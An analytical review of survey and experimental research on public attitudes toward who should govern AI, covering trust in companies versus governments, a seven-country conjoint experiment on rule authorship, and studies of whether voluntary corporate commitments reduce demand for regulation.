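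Professors beat politicians in 14 of the 15 countries. Business executives and civil servants did so in only a few countries, all from the group of Poland, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium and Greece. The measure is relative, so a respondent who gave a professor 3 and politicians 1 would count as preferring the professor, but only 10% to 16% of those who preferred a given outsider rated that outsider below 5.

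People also liked each type of outsider for different reasons. Those who wanted more expertise in government mainly preferred professors, while business executives appealed more to those who wanted ordinary citizens to make political decisions themselves, for example through referendums. Support for executives from this second group is surprising, and it suggests that executives appeal to them less for what they know than for not being politicians.

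Pilet, Vittori and colleagues (2024), in *The Preferred Governing Actors of Populist Supporters*, surveyed about 1,500 people in each of eight European countries in January 2022. Respondents rated their sympathy for each party from 0 to 100. The more they liked a populist party, the more they wanted a bigger political role both for citizens and for business leaders, generals and religious leaders as a group.

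People with full sympathy for right-wing populist parties scored about 0.6 higher than people with none on the index of support for a greater role for business executives, generals and clergy, but only 0.1 higher on the index for scientific experts. For left-wing populist parties, the differences were 0.4 and 0.3. Pilet and colleagues had expected left-wing populists to show little support for business leaders, and admit that they cannot fully explain the result. The figures compare people with one another, so they do not show that most populists want business leaders in government. They also do not show how much of the support is for executives rather than generals or clergy. A "greater role" could mean anything from a seat on an advisory council to a veto.

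It is hard to say how respondents in these surveys would rate a technology founder. They might rate Amodei like a professor if they see him as a scientist, or like an executive if they see him as the head of a very valuable company. In most of the 15 countries, that difference would determine whether he was more or less welcome in government than a politician.

### The condition that decision-makers have nothing to gain

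Hibbing and Theiss-Morse argue that people will let an elite make decisions freely only if its members cannot use their position to enrich themselves. They argue that people most hate a system in which those in charge benefit at everyone else's expense merely because they are in charge. They compare the public to children who care less about getting a privilege than about stopping a sibling from getting it.

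According to *The Demand for Public Consultation*, 91% of Americans, including 97% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats, say that "a few big interests looking out for themselves" run their government. People who believe this could prefer unelected experts without thinking those experts are selfless.

The evidence that people object specifically to self-interest is too thin to support the theory. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse point to the months after the September 11, 2001 attacks, when three in four Americans approved of Congress even though power was moving towards the president, the military and appointed officials. They argue that people were content because politicians seemed to be acting for the common good. But they also say patriotism was a main cause of the high ratings, so the episode is weak evidence that people object to self-interest.

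Neblo and colleagues came closer to a direct test in September 2008. They asked 404 Americans whether they would be more or less interested in getting involved in politics if self-serving officials and special interests had less influence, and then if those groups had more. People who take part in politics only to keep such groups in check should lose interest as the groups lose influence, but only 8% answered that way. Another 62% said they would be more interested if the groups had less influence and less interested if they had more, and 30% gave the same answer both times.

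Respondents saw both versions on one screen, which may have encouraged contrasting answers, and people may say they would get involved but not do it. Still, a ratio of about eight to one is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people would happily ignore politics if their rulers were honest. But the result does not refute the condition about personal gain, because nobody asked these respondents whether they would accept an unelected decision-maker who had nothing to gain.

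Theiss-Morse describes an experiment in which participants dealt with a self-interested decision-maker. Those who had told the decision-maker what they wanted were much more upset with both the outcome and the process than those who had no chance to speak. Her explanation is that it is more galling to lose to someone who looked you in the eye, heard your case and then chose their own benefit. The experiment compares having a say with having none, so it does not show how much more people would have liked a neutral decision-maker. But it suggests that an AI company that consults the public and then does what suits its shareholders may anger people more than if it had not consulted them.

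Of the 15 countries that Rojon and colleagues studied, the Czech Republic was the least favourable to business leaders as ministers. Andrej Babiš, a businessman who faced accusations of corruption and fraud, had recently been its prime minister. Rojon and colleagues suggest that disillusionment may explain the low rating. That is plausible, but evidence from one country with one unpopular businessman cannot show whether people disliked self-dealing or Babiš himself.

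Others doubt that people want neutrality. Bloeser and colleagues (2022), in *Are Stealth Democrats Really Committed to Democracy?*, note that, to their knowledge, nobody had directly tested the claim that stealth democrats want leaders devoted to the common good. They surveyed 1,500 Americans in November 2018, and nearly one in four held strong stealth views. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for such views was 0.38 higher among people who most favoured tough leaders who protect their own side and bend the rules than among people who least favoured them. Discomfort with political disagreement, the original explanation, made a difference of only 0.08 in an analysis that left out the questions about tough leaders.

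Some of that larger effect may come from the questionnaire. People expressed both attitudes by agreeing with statements, so respondents who tend to agree with whatever they read would score high on both. But Muhlberger reached a similar conclusion from separate studies of 568 Pittsburgh residents and 99 young Canadians who took part in public deliberations. Authoritarian attitudes strongly predicted stealth views, and deliberation weakened those views. If these critics are right, some people would accept a powerful founder with enormous interests of his own, provided he seemed to be on their side.

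The wording of the 1998 survey gives another reason for doubt. About as many respondents agreed with the statement about "successful" business people as with the one about "independent" experts, although only "independent" implies having nothing to gain. Perhaps they assumed that a rich person has no need to steal, or gave little thought to motives. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would describe the same scientist to everyone and tell a random half of the respondents that she owned shares in the company whose product she was judging.

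### Whether technology founders meet the condition

All of these surveys are about governing a country, and their questions refer to "business people" or "executives", not the founders of technology companies. An executive who joins a European cabinet serves in a government that parliament can usually bring down. A founder who decides whether to release a model stays in charge of the company that will sell it, and at several AI companies shareholders cannot remove him. But people may well give a founder more freedom over his own product than over a nation's schools and taxes.

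In AI, it is also harder to find people with both of the qualities that made experts attractive in the surveys, knowledge and the lack of a financial stake. An epidemiologist at a university can know a great deal about a virus without earning anything from the decision to close schools, but many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them, and often own shares in those companies. Theiss-Morse reports that Americans consider even their elected officials grossly overpaid, and a founder can make far more than an official from a successful release.

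The condition concerns people who gain at others' expense. A founder could fairly argue that most product decisions do not meet it, because a company that earns money from a chatbot that customers like has given them something in return. But a dangerous release earns the company money while putting people who never bought anything at risk, and Hibbing and Theiss-Morse would expect people to object most strongly in such cases.

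Some companies have tried to give people with no financial stake a role in governance. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are closer than Anthropic's founders to the neutral decision-makers the theory describes, but they seldom decide on releases themselves.

The condition that decision-makers must not gain personally might also explain why Americans sided with Anthropic in March 2026 but with the government in June. The company stood to lose money by its refusal in March, but in June it was defending sales that it stood to profit from.

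The two earlier explanations, a preference for the stricter limit and respect for a company's right to refuse a customer, predict the same pattern. To tell them apart, researchers would need a dispute in which a company demands a strict rule that would hurt its competitors more than itself. Verasight found that only 9% of Americans thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public. This suggests that many would notice the company's motive, though they might still support the rule.

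## Experiments on who should write the rules for AI

Writing a rule is a much smaller power than running a country, so a person who would never want an executive in the cabinet might still let Google draft a rule on facial recognition. Ordinary polls rarely isolate opinions about who writes a rule. The AI Policy Institute's question, for example, combined writing the standards with judging whether companies met them.

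A conjoint experiment varies such factors at random to separate their effects. Researchers have run few experiments on public attitudes to AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that 12.4% used survey experiments and 10.4% compared several countries. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) did both, surveying 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

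### How the experiment worked

Each respondent saw two invented proposals for regulating AI side by side and chose one. The proposals had three features, each with two versions:

- the purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation;
- the author was either government authorities or technology firms;
- the rules applied at either the national or the international level.

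A computer picked the versions at random. One pair might compare a national safety rule written by a government with an international innovation rule written by technology firms. Every respondent made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, for a total of 128,151 choices.

Because of the random mixing, government proposals had on average the same purposes and levels as proposals from firms, so any preference for government proposals must have been due to who wrote them. Lundgren and Tallberg found that safety proposals won about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. Government proposals beat those from firms by only about 3 points, and international proposals beat national ones by the same margin.

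These gaps understate how strongly people favored one author over the other when the two proposals in a pair had different authors. Three features with two versions each make eight possible proposals, and the software never paired a proposal with an identical one. Three of a proposal's seven possible opponents had the same author, so the authors matched in about 43% of pairs. When two government proposals were paired, one won and the other lost, so government proposals averaged 50% in those pairs regardless of what people thought of governments. Only the other 57% of pairs can show a preference between authors.

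Let *p* be the share of those pairs in which people chose the government proposal. Government proposals then win 0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × *p* of the time, and firms' proposals win 0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × (1 − *p*). The gap between them is 0.57 × (2*p* − 1). The exact gap for authorship was 2.9 points, so *p* is about 52.5%. For safety, the gap was 12.5 points, so the equivalent share is about 61%. Both percentages are estimates derived from the published gaps.

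A majority of 52.5% is very small. Respondents picked the first proposal on the page 55.8% of the time, so coming first helped a proposal more than being written by a government did. Because the order was random, this did not bias the averages, but it suggests that many people were choosing casually. Only 61% passed an attention check, and those who did had slightly stronger preferences.

The preference for government authors also barely existed at the start of the survey. Lundgren and Tallberg report that, compared with the first group of three choices, it was 4.0 points stronger in the second group and 2.9 points stronger in the third. Since the average across all three groups was 2.9 points, the preference in the first group must have been only about 0.6 points. People may have come to care about authorship after thinking about it, or they may have only noticed it after seeing it several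 times. The preference for safety did not change significantly between groups.

### Purpose mattered more than authorship

Firms' safety rules were more popular than governments' innovation rules. Lundgren and Tallberg estimate that a national safety proposal from technology firms would win about 53% of its contests, and a national innovation proposal from a government about 44%. The most popular combination, international safety rules from governments, would win 59%. Lundgren and Tallberg consider it closest to the European Union's approach. The least popular, national innovation rules from firms, which they liken to current American policy, would win 41%.

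This fits the research that Lünich and Starke reviewed, in which people judged AI governance partly by its results. But respondents had to take each proposal's purpose as given, so the experiment shows that people would approve of safety rules from a company without showing whether they would believe a company that offered them. In real life, a company has to persuade people that its rules put safety first, which is hard when many Americans suspect that AI companies' proposals are self-interested.

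The preference for safety is also large partly because of the wording, since few people will oppose "people's safety against AI harms". In a survey for Google of about 21,000 adults in 21 countries, Ipsos (2026) found that 58% thought it more important to foster advances in science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation, while 41% preferred to protect affected industries through regulation. This wording made innovation more attractive, because medical advances are more appealing than "technological innovation" and industries get less sympathy than people. Differences between countries also depend on the wording. Stanford HAI notes that India was one of the few countries in Google's survey to favour regulation, yet Indians had one of the weakest preferences for safety in the conjoint experiment.

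People favoured safety by 12 to 14 points in all three areas of AI use, but their views on who should write the rules varied by area. They favoured governments over firms by 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 in warfare, but by only 0.6 in the workplace, which could easily be chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private authority in workplaces because firms are the main users of AI there.

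A government that writes the rules for AI in policing and warfare is likewise regulating itself, since its police and army are the main users. Respondents still preferred that governments write the rules in those areas. This need not conflict with Americans' support for Anthropic against the Pentagon, because the company was refusing a customer, not offering to write the rules of war. The comparison is loose, because the figures for policing and warfare combine all seven countries.

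### Why people who distrust companies might accept their rules

In Anthropic's survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. In the conjoint experiment, Americans chose the government's proposal about 52.5% of the time when the proposals had different authors. That majority is much smaller than the low trust in companies might suggest.

One reason for the small majority is that every proposal, even one written by firms, would restrict what companies can do. Someone who fears having no rules at all could therefore support a firm's proposal without trusting the firm. Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and changing the author from a government to technology firms lowered the rating by just 0.07. Even the least popular combination would score about 4.5, above the neutral midpoint of 4.

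Respondents may also have pictured firms drafting rules that someone else would enforce. Lundgren and Tallberg introduced the option as "private self-regulation", but each later choice named only the "actors developing the proposed regulation". The AI Policy Institute's question ruled out that interpretation, which may be one reason a much larger majority of its respondents favoured government.

Distrust of governments also reduces the majority, and respondents who distrusted both possible authors of the rules had no third option. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, reported by Stanford HAI, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and the highest share was 81%, in Singapore.

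Many Americans want more regulation of AI despite low trust in government. A survey covering all 50 states, also in Stanford HAI's report, asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Nationally, 41% feared it would not go far enough, 27% feared it would go too far, and about a third were unsure.

The conjoint method makes some strong preferences look weak, because it combines which author people prefer with how often authorship decides their choice. Among people who took a side in the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% chose the government (62 out of 86). Suppose 72% of Americans would prefer a government author if nothing else differed, but authorship decides only one choice in nine, and people make the other eight for unrelated reasons. The government's proposal would then win 72% of the choices decided by authorship and 50% of the rest, or about 52.4% overall,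 which is almost exactly the American result.

The numbers in this example are only illustrative, but they show that the poll and the experiment can both be right. Most Americans may prefer that the government write the rules while caring much more about what the rules are for. If so, a politician who campaigned only on taking rule-writing away from companies would have many supporters, but few of them would care strongly about the issue.

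### Differences between countries

The table below shows the gaps for each country in the experiment, in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the other option, and an asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The last column shows the share of people who trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly in the 2025 Ipsos survey. Stanford HAI reports no figure for China from that survey.

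| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national | Trust own government on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 | 48% |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 | – |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 49% |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 | 65% |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 | 55% |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 39% |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* | 31% |

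The seven gaps for authorship average 2.9 points, but only 1.6 without China. Lundgren and Tallberg classify China as a closed autocracy, so a Chinese respondent's preference for "government authorities" over companies is not a preference for control by elected representatives. Some Chinese respondents may also have hesitated to rank companies above the state, although the researchers promised confidentiality.

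Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms, choosing them about 52% of the time when the options had different authors. South Africans leaned the same way, but that result could be due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to other institutions where states are less able to govern complex technologies. But in both countries, the preference for firms appeared only in the workplace questions. A government that struggles to regulate AI in workplaces would presumably struggle to regulate it in policing too, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

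Countries where more people trust the government to regulate AI did not show a stronger preference for government authors. Americans and Britons reported the least trust but clearly preferred their governments to firms, while Indians reported the most trust and had no clear preference. This may be because preferences also depend on how much people trust companies. Respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey generally trusted technology companies more than governments, especially in India and South Africa, so Indians who trust their government may trust technology companies even more. Across the whole sample, people who trusted their government more had a stronger preference for government authors, but six countries are too few to tell whether national levels of trust matter.

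For people outside the countries where the leading labs are based, government control would mean control by a foreign government. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China. Moving a decision from Anthropic to the American government would give it to another institution that most people in the typical country surveyed do not trust.

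International rules would answer part of that objection, and people in five of the seven countries preferred them. The exceptions were the two leading AI powers, China, where respondents preferred national rules, and the United States, where they had no clear preference. Multinational partnerships were among the more popular options in the RAND survey, so Americans' support for international control may depend on how researchers describe it.

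### Differences within countries

Left- and right-leaning respondents had similar views on who should write the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg found only a modest difference between them, though they had expected the left to prefer governments more strongly. They measured ideology by attitudes to income equality, public ownership and welfare, not by party. The large gaps between Democrats and Republicans over Anthropic and the Pentagon may therefore reflect feelings about the Trump administration more than beliefs about the role of the state.

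Respondents familiar with AI preferred government authors for the rules more strongly than other respondents did, and they were no more willing to let companies write them. About 23% of respondents counted as familiar, meaning they correctly identified an example of AI, a company that develops it (Anthropic was the right answer) and a feared consequence.

Respondents with high incomes, high levels of education and professional or managerial jobs had an 8.6-point stronger preference for government over firms than those with none of these, and an 8.5-point weaker preference for safety over innovation. Differences between countries may explain some of this. In the sample, 48% of Indian and 35% of Chinese respondents had high incomes by their own country's standards, compared with about 13% of Americans, Britons and Germans. The well-off group therefore probably included many Chinese respondents,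 who strongly preferred government over firms and had only a weak preference for safety over innovation.

### Whether distrust of companies makes people want regulation

If people want regulation mainly because they distrust companies such as OpenAI, the companies could weaken that demand by earning trust, but a better reputation would not help much if people want regulation regardless. Two studies appear to have conflicting findings on whether distrust is the main reason.

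Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults conducted from May to July 2023. They measured trust in the industry by asking how far people trusted the companies, whether the makers of large language models put safety over profits, and whether the creators of an AI could control all its current and future versions. They compared this trust with support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced AI, including systems smarter than humans.

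People who trusted the industry more were less supportive of both policies. Bullock and colleagues measured this relationship in standard deviations, a unit for how much answers typically vary. Among people with similar backgrounds and similar trust in government and in AI itself, each extra standard deviation of trust in the industry went with 0.27 standard deviations less support for a slowdown and 0.11 less for bans. After they also accounted for how dangerous people thought AI was, the first figure fell to 0.14 and the link with bans disappeared. Perceived danger was a much stronger predictor, at 0.49 for a slowdown and 0.59 for bans.

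Greater trust in government, by contrast, was associated with more support for both policies, but only when comparing people with similar levels of trust in companies and similar levels of trust in AI. Without such adjustments, Bullock and colleagues found almost no relationship between their main measure of trust in government and support for a slowdown (a correlation of −0.05). People who trust government also tend to trust companies, and the effects of the two kinds of trust seem to offset each other.

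In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, people with high trust in technology companies scored 0.13 points higher than people with low trust on a seven-point scale of agreement that AI requires regulation, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they counted only whether people agreed, the high-trust group had about 30% higher odds of agreeing (a coefficient of 0.262, and e^0.262 ≈ 1.30). That difference was statistically significant and in the opposite direction to the American result.

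Differences in method explain much of the disagreement. Lundgren and Tallberg adjusted for perceived risk, so their results should be compared with the American figures that were also adjusted for it, 0.14 for a slowdown and nothing for bans. The measures of trust also differ. Bullock and colleagues' question about controlling every future version of an AI is partly about danger, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked about "technology companies", which could include phone makers.

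The samples also differ. Americans in mid-2023 had known ChatGPT for only a few months, while Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed seven countries two years later and combined the results. Their average could hide a negative link in the United States if the link was positive elsewhere.

The remaining difference is most likely because the studies asked about different policies. Someone who trusts OpenAI may well oppose slowing it down but agree that AI needs rules, as OpenAI's own leaders say it does. Agreement that AI requires regulation averaged between 4.8 and 5.6 out of 7 in every country that Lundgren and Tallberg studied, so it is common among people with very different opinions of the industry. Asking the same people both kinds of question would test this explanation. Neither study can show that changing people's trust would change their support, because both only compared people at one point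 in time.

Trust in technology companies did affect whom people wanted to write the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high trust in these companies had a weaker preference for rules written by governments than people with low trust, but still slightly preferred them to be written by governments. This is a small example of people trusting an actor without wanting it to decide. It also suggests that a company with a better reputation would face less resistance to writing rules, but might not persuade people that it alone should write them.

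### What people want developers to change in AI's answers

Companies also write rules for how their models should answer, and people support some of the aims behind those rules more than others. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024. Respondents rated how important four features were when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The average ratings were as follows.

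| Feature | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias and ensure fairness | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive values and an aspirational view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

In both countries, people cared least about AI that promotes a vision of a better society. A company that publishes its model's values may therefore find more support for passages on preventing harm than for any on improving the world. But even this feature scored above the midpoint, and respondents did not have to give up one feature to get another. They also answered as customers choosing a service, and a high rating for safety doesn't show whether someone wants OpenAI or parliament to decide what counts as dangerous.

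Americans gave higher ratings than Germans to everything except aspirational values, where the difference was not significant. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch attribute this to greater experience with AI in the United States, where 11% of respondents never used it, compared with 27% in Germany. Americans may also tend to give higher ratings in general. The conjoint experiment avoided this problem by making respondents choose between proposals, and in it Germans preferred safety to innovation by 21 points and Americans by 17. The ratings may reflect the same difference, since Germans rated safety above accuracy and Americans rated accuracy highest. Americans' higher safety scores therefore probably don't mean that safety is a higher priority for them than for Germans.

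Companies that restrict their models' answers may also face fewer free speech objections than social media companies do. Earlier research often found that concern for free speech made people more resistant to moderating online posts. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that stronger supporters of free speech rated measures against harmful content and bias slightly higher. They suggest that people may not think of a chatbot's answers as speech in the same way as another person's words.

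## Experiments on whether voluntary rules reduce demand for law

Companies can sometimes head off a strict law by adopting modest rules of their own. Malhotra (2019), a political economist at Stanford, thinks the vaping company JUUL restricted shop sales of sweet and fruity flavours to avoid a possible ban on every flavour. If the tactic works on the public, AI companies' safety frameworks could prolong private control by making people less likely to demand a law.

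Egorov and Harstad, in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model self-regulation by firms mathematically. If there is no regulator, being able to regulate itself leaves a firm worse off, because activists have a reason to boycott it until it adopts its own rules. If there is a regulator, the firm regulates itself to pre-empt public rules.

*Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) explains why voluntary action by firms might reduce public demand for law, as firms hope. The more voluntary action people think firms are taking, the less they expect a new law to achieve. For example, a law requiring cars to travel 60 miles per gallon would save about 8.3 gallons over 1,000 miles if cars now travel 40 miles per gallon, but only about 3.3 if carmakers have already raised that to 50. People also expect further improvements to cost more, which reduces their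 demand for law as well.

### The environmental experiments

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested the hypothesis on American voters, environmental activists and government officials. The activists included 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, who completed a survey in late 2013. The researchers also emailed 10,710 people who had signed an online petition on climate change, and 16% of them clicked through.

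*Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018) gives the questions for six issues. Respondents first read an argument for and an argument against a strict law, and said whether the government should adopt it. They then answered again, supposing that every company in the industry had voluntarily taken a smaller step. In another scenario, only half the companies had taken the step. The researchers also varied how demanding the step was.

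| Issue | Proposed law | Modest promise | Demanding promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluefin tuna | Ban sales | Stop fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | Stop fishing in 40% |
| Cars | At least 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | At least 40 | At least 50 |
| Genetically modified food | Ban it | Label it from 2020 | Label it from 2014 |
| Neonic insecticides | Ban them | Train farmers in safe use | Also refuse to sell for crops that attract bees |
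| Plastic food packaging | Ban it | 30% recycled content | 70% recycled content |
| Wind turbines | Ban them where birds are at risk | Cut bird deaths by 25% | Cut them by 60% |

Even modest promises reduced support for the strict law in all three groups, including activists, who had already donated money, signed petitions or joined a campaigning organisation.

The researchers also simulated what their results could mean for political outcomes. Malhotra reports that supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry made a modest promise, and 4% when it made a demanding one. When only half the companies took part, supporters' chance of prevailing apparently fell only slightly. These percentages are shares of simulated cases, and when opinion is closely divided, a few people changing sides can reverse many outcomes. The drop from 68%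 to 16% therefore does not mean that half of the public changed its mind.

### Why participation mattered more than ambition

Malhotra suggests that people see a voluntary programme as a substitute for law only when the whole industry joins. A law binds every tuna fleet, but if only half of the fleets agree to stay out of some waters, the others can still fish there and may even catch more. People may also think it unfair that companies that refuse to join gain an advantage over those that do.

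The preference for full participation doesn't always match the environmental benefit. If the packaging manufacturers are all the same size and half of them use 70% recycled content, the industry averages at least 35%, even if the rest use none. If all of them make the modest promise, the average could be as low as 30%. Yet the second arrangement reduced support for a ban far more, if opinion on plastic followed the general pattern. Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective", meaning that companies can reduce political pressure with little real improvement.

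The questionnaire may explain part of this result. Its wording implies that respondents considered a promise by the whole industry first and one by half of it second, so the second probably looked worse by comparison. Respondents could also easily tell that half the industry was missing, but they apparently saw only one level of ambition per issue, so someone who read that wind companies would cut bird deaths by 25% had no easy way of knowing that 60% was feasible.

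More importantly for AI, respondents had to assume that the companies took the promised steps. The experiment therefore shows how people react to voluntary action they accept as real, whereas in ordinary life they have to decide whether to believe a company's announcement.

### Replications and failures

In a later American experiment, companies' promises of reform made state intervention seem less important to people across the political spectrum, "regardless of credibility" (Amengual and Bartley, 2022, *Global Markets, Corporate Assurances, and the Legitimacy of State Intervention*). Amengual and Bartley surveyed 4,489 adults in early 2020 about labour and environmental problems in global supply chains. Each scenario randomly combined a product, a problem, a statement from campaigners, a statement from companies and a description of those companies.

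Promises reduced support for intervention only when they were about reform. Corporate messages about ethics, charity and community did not reduce it, according to the American Sociological Association's summary, *Exploitation, Corporate Responsibility, or State Regulation?* (2022). Amengual and Bartley suggest that people may want someone to deal with a distant problem and see companies as well placed to do it, even without trusting them much. If the same is true of AI, a company's promises would reduce demand for law even if it had a poor reputation. A specific promise to test models for dangerous abilities should also reduce that demand more than a statement about benefiting humanity.

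In Kolcava's own experiment, with 2,112 Swiss citizens in 2019, reading about companies' voluntary environmental efforts did not, on average, significantly change support for compulsory reports or for strict legislation. Some respondents read that supermarkets were voluntarily cutting plastic waste, or that car importers were voluntarily cutting emissions. Others read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure.

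The most likely reason is that respondents noticed the efforts but did not expect them to work. They rated the companies' effort higher than the comparison group did, but did not rate the measures as more effective. In Kolcava's terms, the text did not raise *L* enough to matter. The estimates are also imprecise. For compulsory reports on plastic, the change was −0.22 on a seven-point scale, with a 95% range of roughly −0.49 to +0.05, so a fall of nearly half a point remains possible.

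The Swiss results also differed between groups. The text about voluntary efforts lowered support for government action among left-leaning people and those most concerned about the environment, and raised it slightly, though not significantly, among people on the right. As with the American activists, promises had the most effect on people who would otherwise press for a law. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021), a study built around a national referendum, further supports the hypothesis.

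By contrast, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) found that announcements that companies had changed their practices could increase public support for legislation, depending on people's politics. Its two studies covered practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. One possible reason for the increase is that an announcement alerts people to a problem they had not thought needed a law.

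The studies also asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about legislation requiring the practice that companies had already adopted, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went further. A shopper who learns that supermarkets have switched to cage-free eggs has evidence that a cage-free law is affordable. A driver who learns that carmakers will reach 50 miles per gallon may decide that a 60-mpg rule is excessive. Voluntary action could therefore increase support for laws requiring what companies have promised and reduce support for stricter ones. None of these studies tested both kinds of law on the same issue, but this explanation would reconcile most of their findings.

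### Evidence from digital technology

Researchers do not seem to have tested whether AI companies' commitments reduce demand for law. In the closest experiment, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked people to imagine working for a technology company whose largest model had feelings. With no further information, 42% of the public supported the project. Support was 21% among those who read that the company had no safeguards against the model suffering. People evidently care whether safeguards exist, at least when someone points out that they are missing. But the experiment measured approval of a project rather than demand for legislation, and the safeguards were meant to protect the AI, not the public.

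For some digital services, there may be little demand for law. Reuters Institute's *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content* covers social media, search engines and generative AI tools in eight countries. Most people wanted the companies to be responsible for content policies, though many also thought that platforms should do more about false information. A company's promise about dangerous releases could therefore reduce demand for law more than a promise about a chatbot's answers, since majorities of Americans want the government to review powerful models.

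### What would have to hold for AI

AI companies' safety commitments can reassure only people who have heard of them, and pollsters have seldom, if ever, asked whether the public has. Awareness is probably low, since only about half of American adults had heard of Claude in June 2026, and far fewer are likely to know what Anthropic's safety framework contains. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it, which suggests that people who follow the subject aren't reassured. But these respondents may have been more worried to begin with, so the finding doesn't show how they reacted to any commitment.

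The tactic might still work despite low public awareness of the commitments. Legislators, officials and campaigners are much more likely to know about them, and in the environmental experiments officials and activists also responded to voluntary action. If AI companies persuaded those groups that a law was unnecessary, the wider public might never get to consider one.

Public distrust looks like a bigger obstacle to reducing demand for law through voluntary commitments. Verasight describes "broad skepticism of the ability of AI companies to self-regulate", and few Americans think the companies' regulatory proposals are mainly meant to protect the public. The Swiss experiment suggests that unpersuasive claims will not reduce demand for law. Amengual and Bartley's results suggest otherwise, so widespread distrust does not prove that commitments have no effect.

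Industry-wide participation is partly in place. Sixteen companies signed the safety commitments the White House arranged in 2023, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), and governments obtained further promises at a 2024 summit in Seoul. But the public cannot tell from a list of signatories which developers are missing, and a single developer outside the agreement can release a model that endangers everyone.

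So far, voluntary commitments have not satisfied most American voters. Almost three years after the White House agreement, the AI Policy Institute found that voters still preferred required reviews to voluntary ones by nearly three to one. No poll can show whether that margin would have been larger if the companies had promised nothing.

### How promises could increase demand for law

When a company follows its own rule, opponents find it harder to argue that the rule is impossible or ruinously expensive, and lawmakers can then copy it. American state laws and European rules on AI have already built on company safety frameworks. Those laws mostly make existing practices compulsory, so Dana and Nadler's result probably predicts public reactions to them better than the environmental experiments on bans do. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* proposes that legislators use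 corporate endorsements when informing the public.

Some firms may want this outcome. Dana and Nadler mention the theory that a company might adopt costly standards to trigger tougher regulation and raise its rivals' costs. Many Americans suspect AI companies of something similar. If they are right, a company could make a voluntary commitment to bring about a law that suits it rather than to avoid one.

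There is only weak evidence that broken promises turn people against self-regulation. In Kolcava's experiment, another group read the companies' environmental claims and then a magazine-style article accusing the companies of greenwashing. This group rated the measures' effectiveness 0.68 points lower than the comparison group did on a seven-point scale, a large difference. Its support for compulsory reporting was only 0.16 points higher than that of people who had read the claims alone, and its support for strict legislation did not differ significantly.

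The accusation's effect varied. It raised support for compulsory reports from car importers by 0.27 points compared with the claims alone, and it tended to increase demand for law among right-leaning people, who initially supported it less. Many people already wanted legislation on plastic waste, which left less room for an increase. The same could be true of required safety reviews for AI. But the article accused companies of exaggerating their achievements, and people might react more strongly if an AI company abandoned a specific safety promise and someone was hurt.

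### An experiment on AI commitments

Results about tuna or plastic may not hold for AI. Most people can picture a ban on plastic bottles, but few could say whether a test for bioweapons knowledge is demanding. The kind of harm also matters. Amengual and Bartley found more support for government bans for child labour or toxic chemicals than for wage theft, so people who see AI as a mortal danger may not accept a voluntary promise that would satisfy them about packaging.

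A direct test would give each respondent one of five short news reports about leading AI developers:

- a report that does not mention safety commitments;
- all of them promise to publish the results of safety tests;
- all of them promise to let outside auditors block a release;
- all but one promise to publish their results;
- all of them promise to publish their results, and one later breaks the promise.

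Every respondent would then give an opinion on two laws, one requiring companies to publish safety tests and a stricter one requiring government approval before release. Because each person would read only one report, the order of the scenarios could not affect the answers. The reports should present the promises as company announcements, without asking respondents to assume they are true. Separate questions should measure whether people believe them. The researchers could also offer respondents a chance to write to a legislator, and repeat the questions a month later to see whether any effect lasts.

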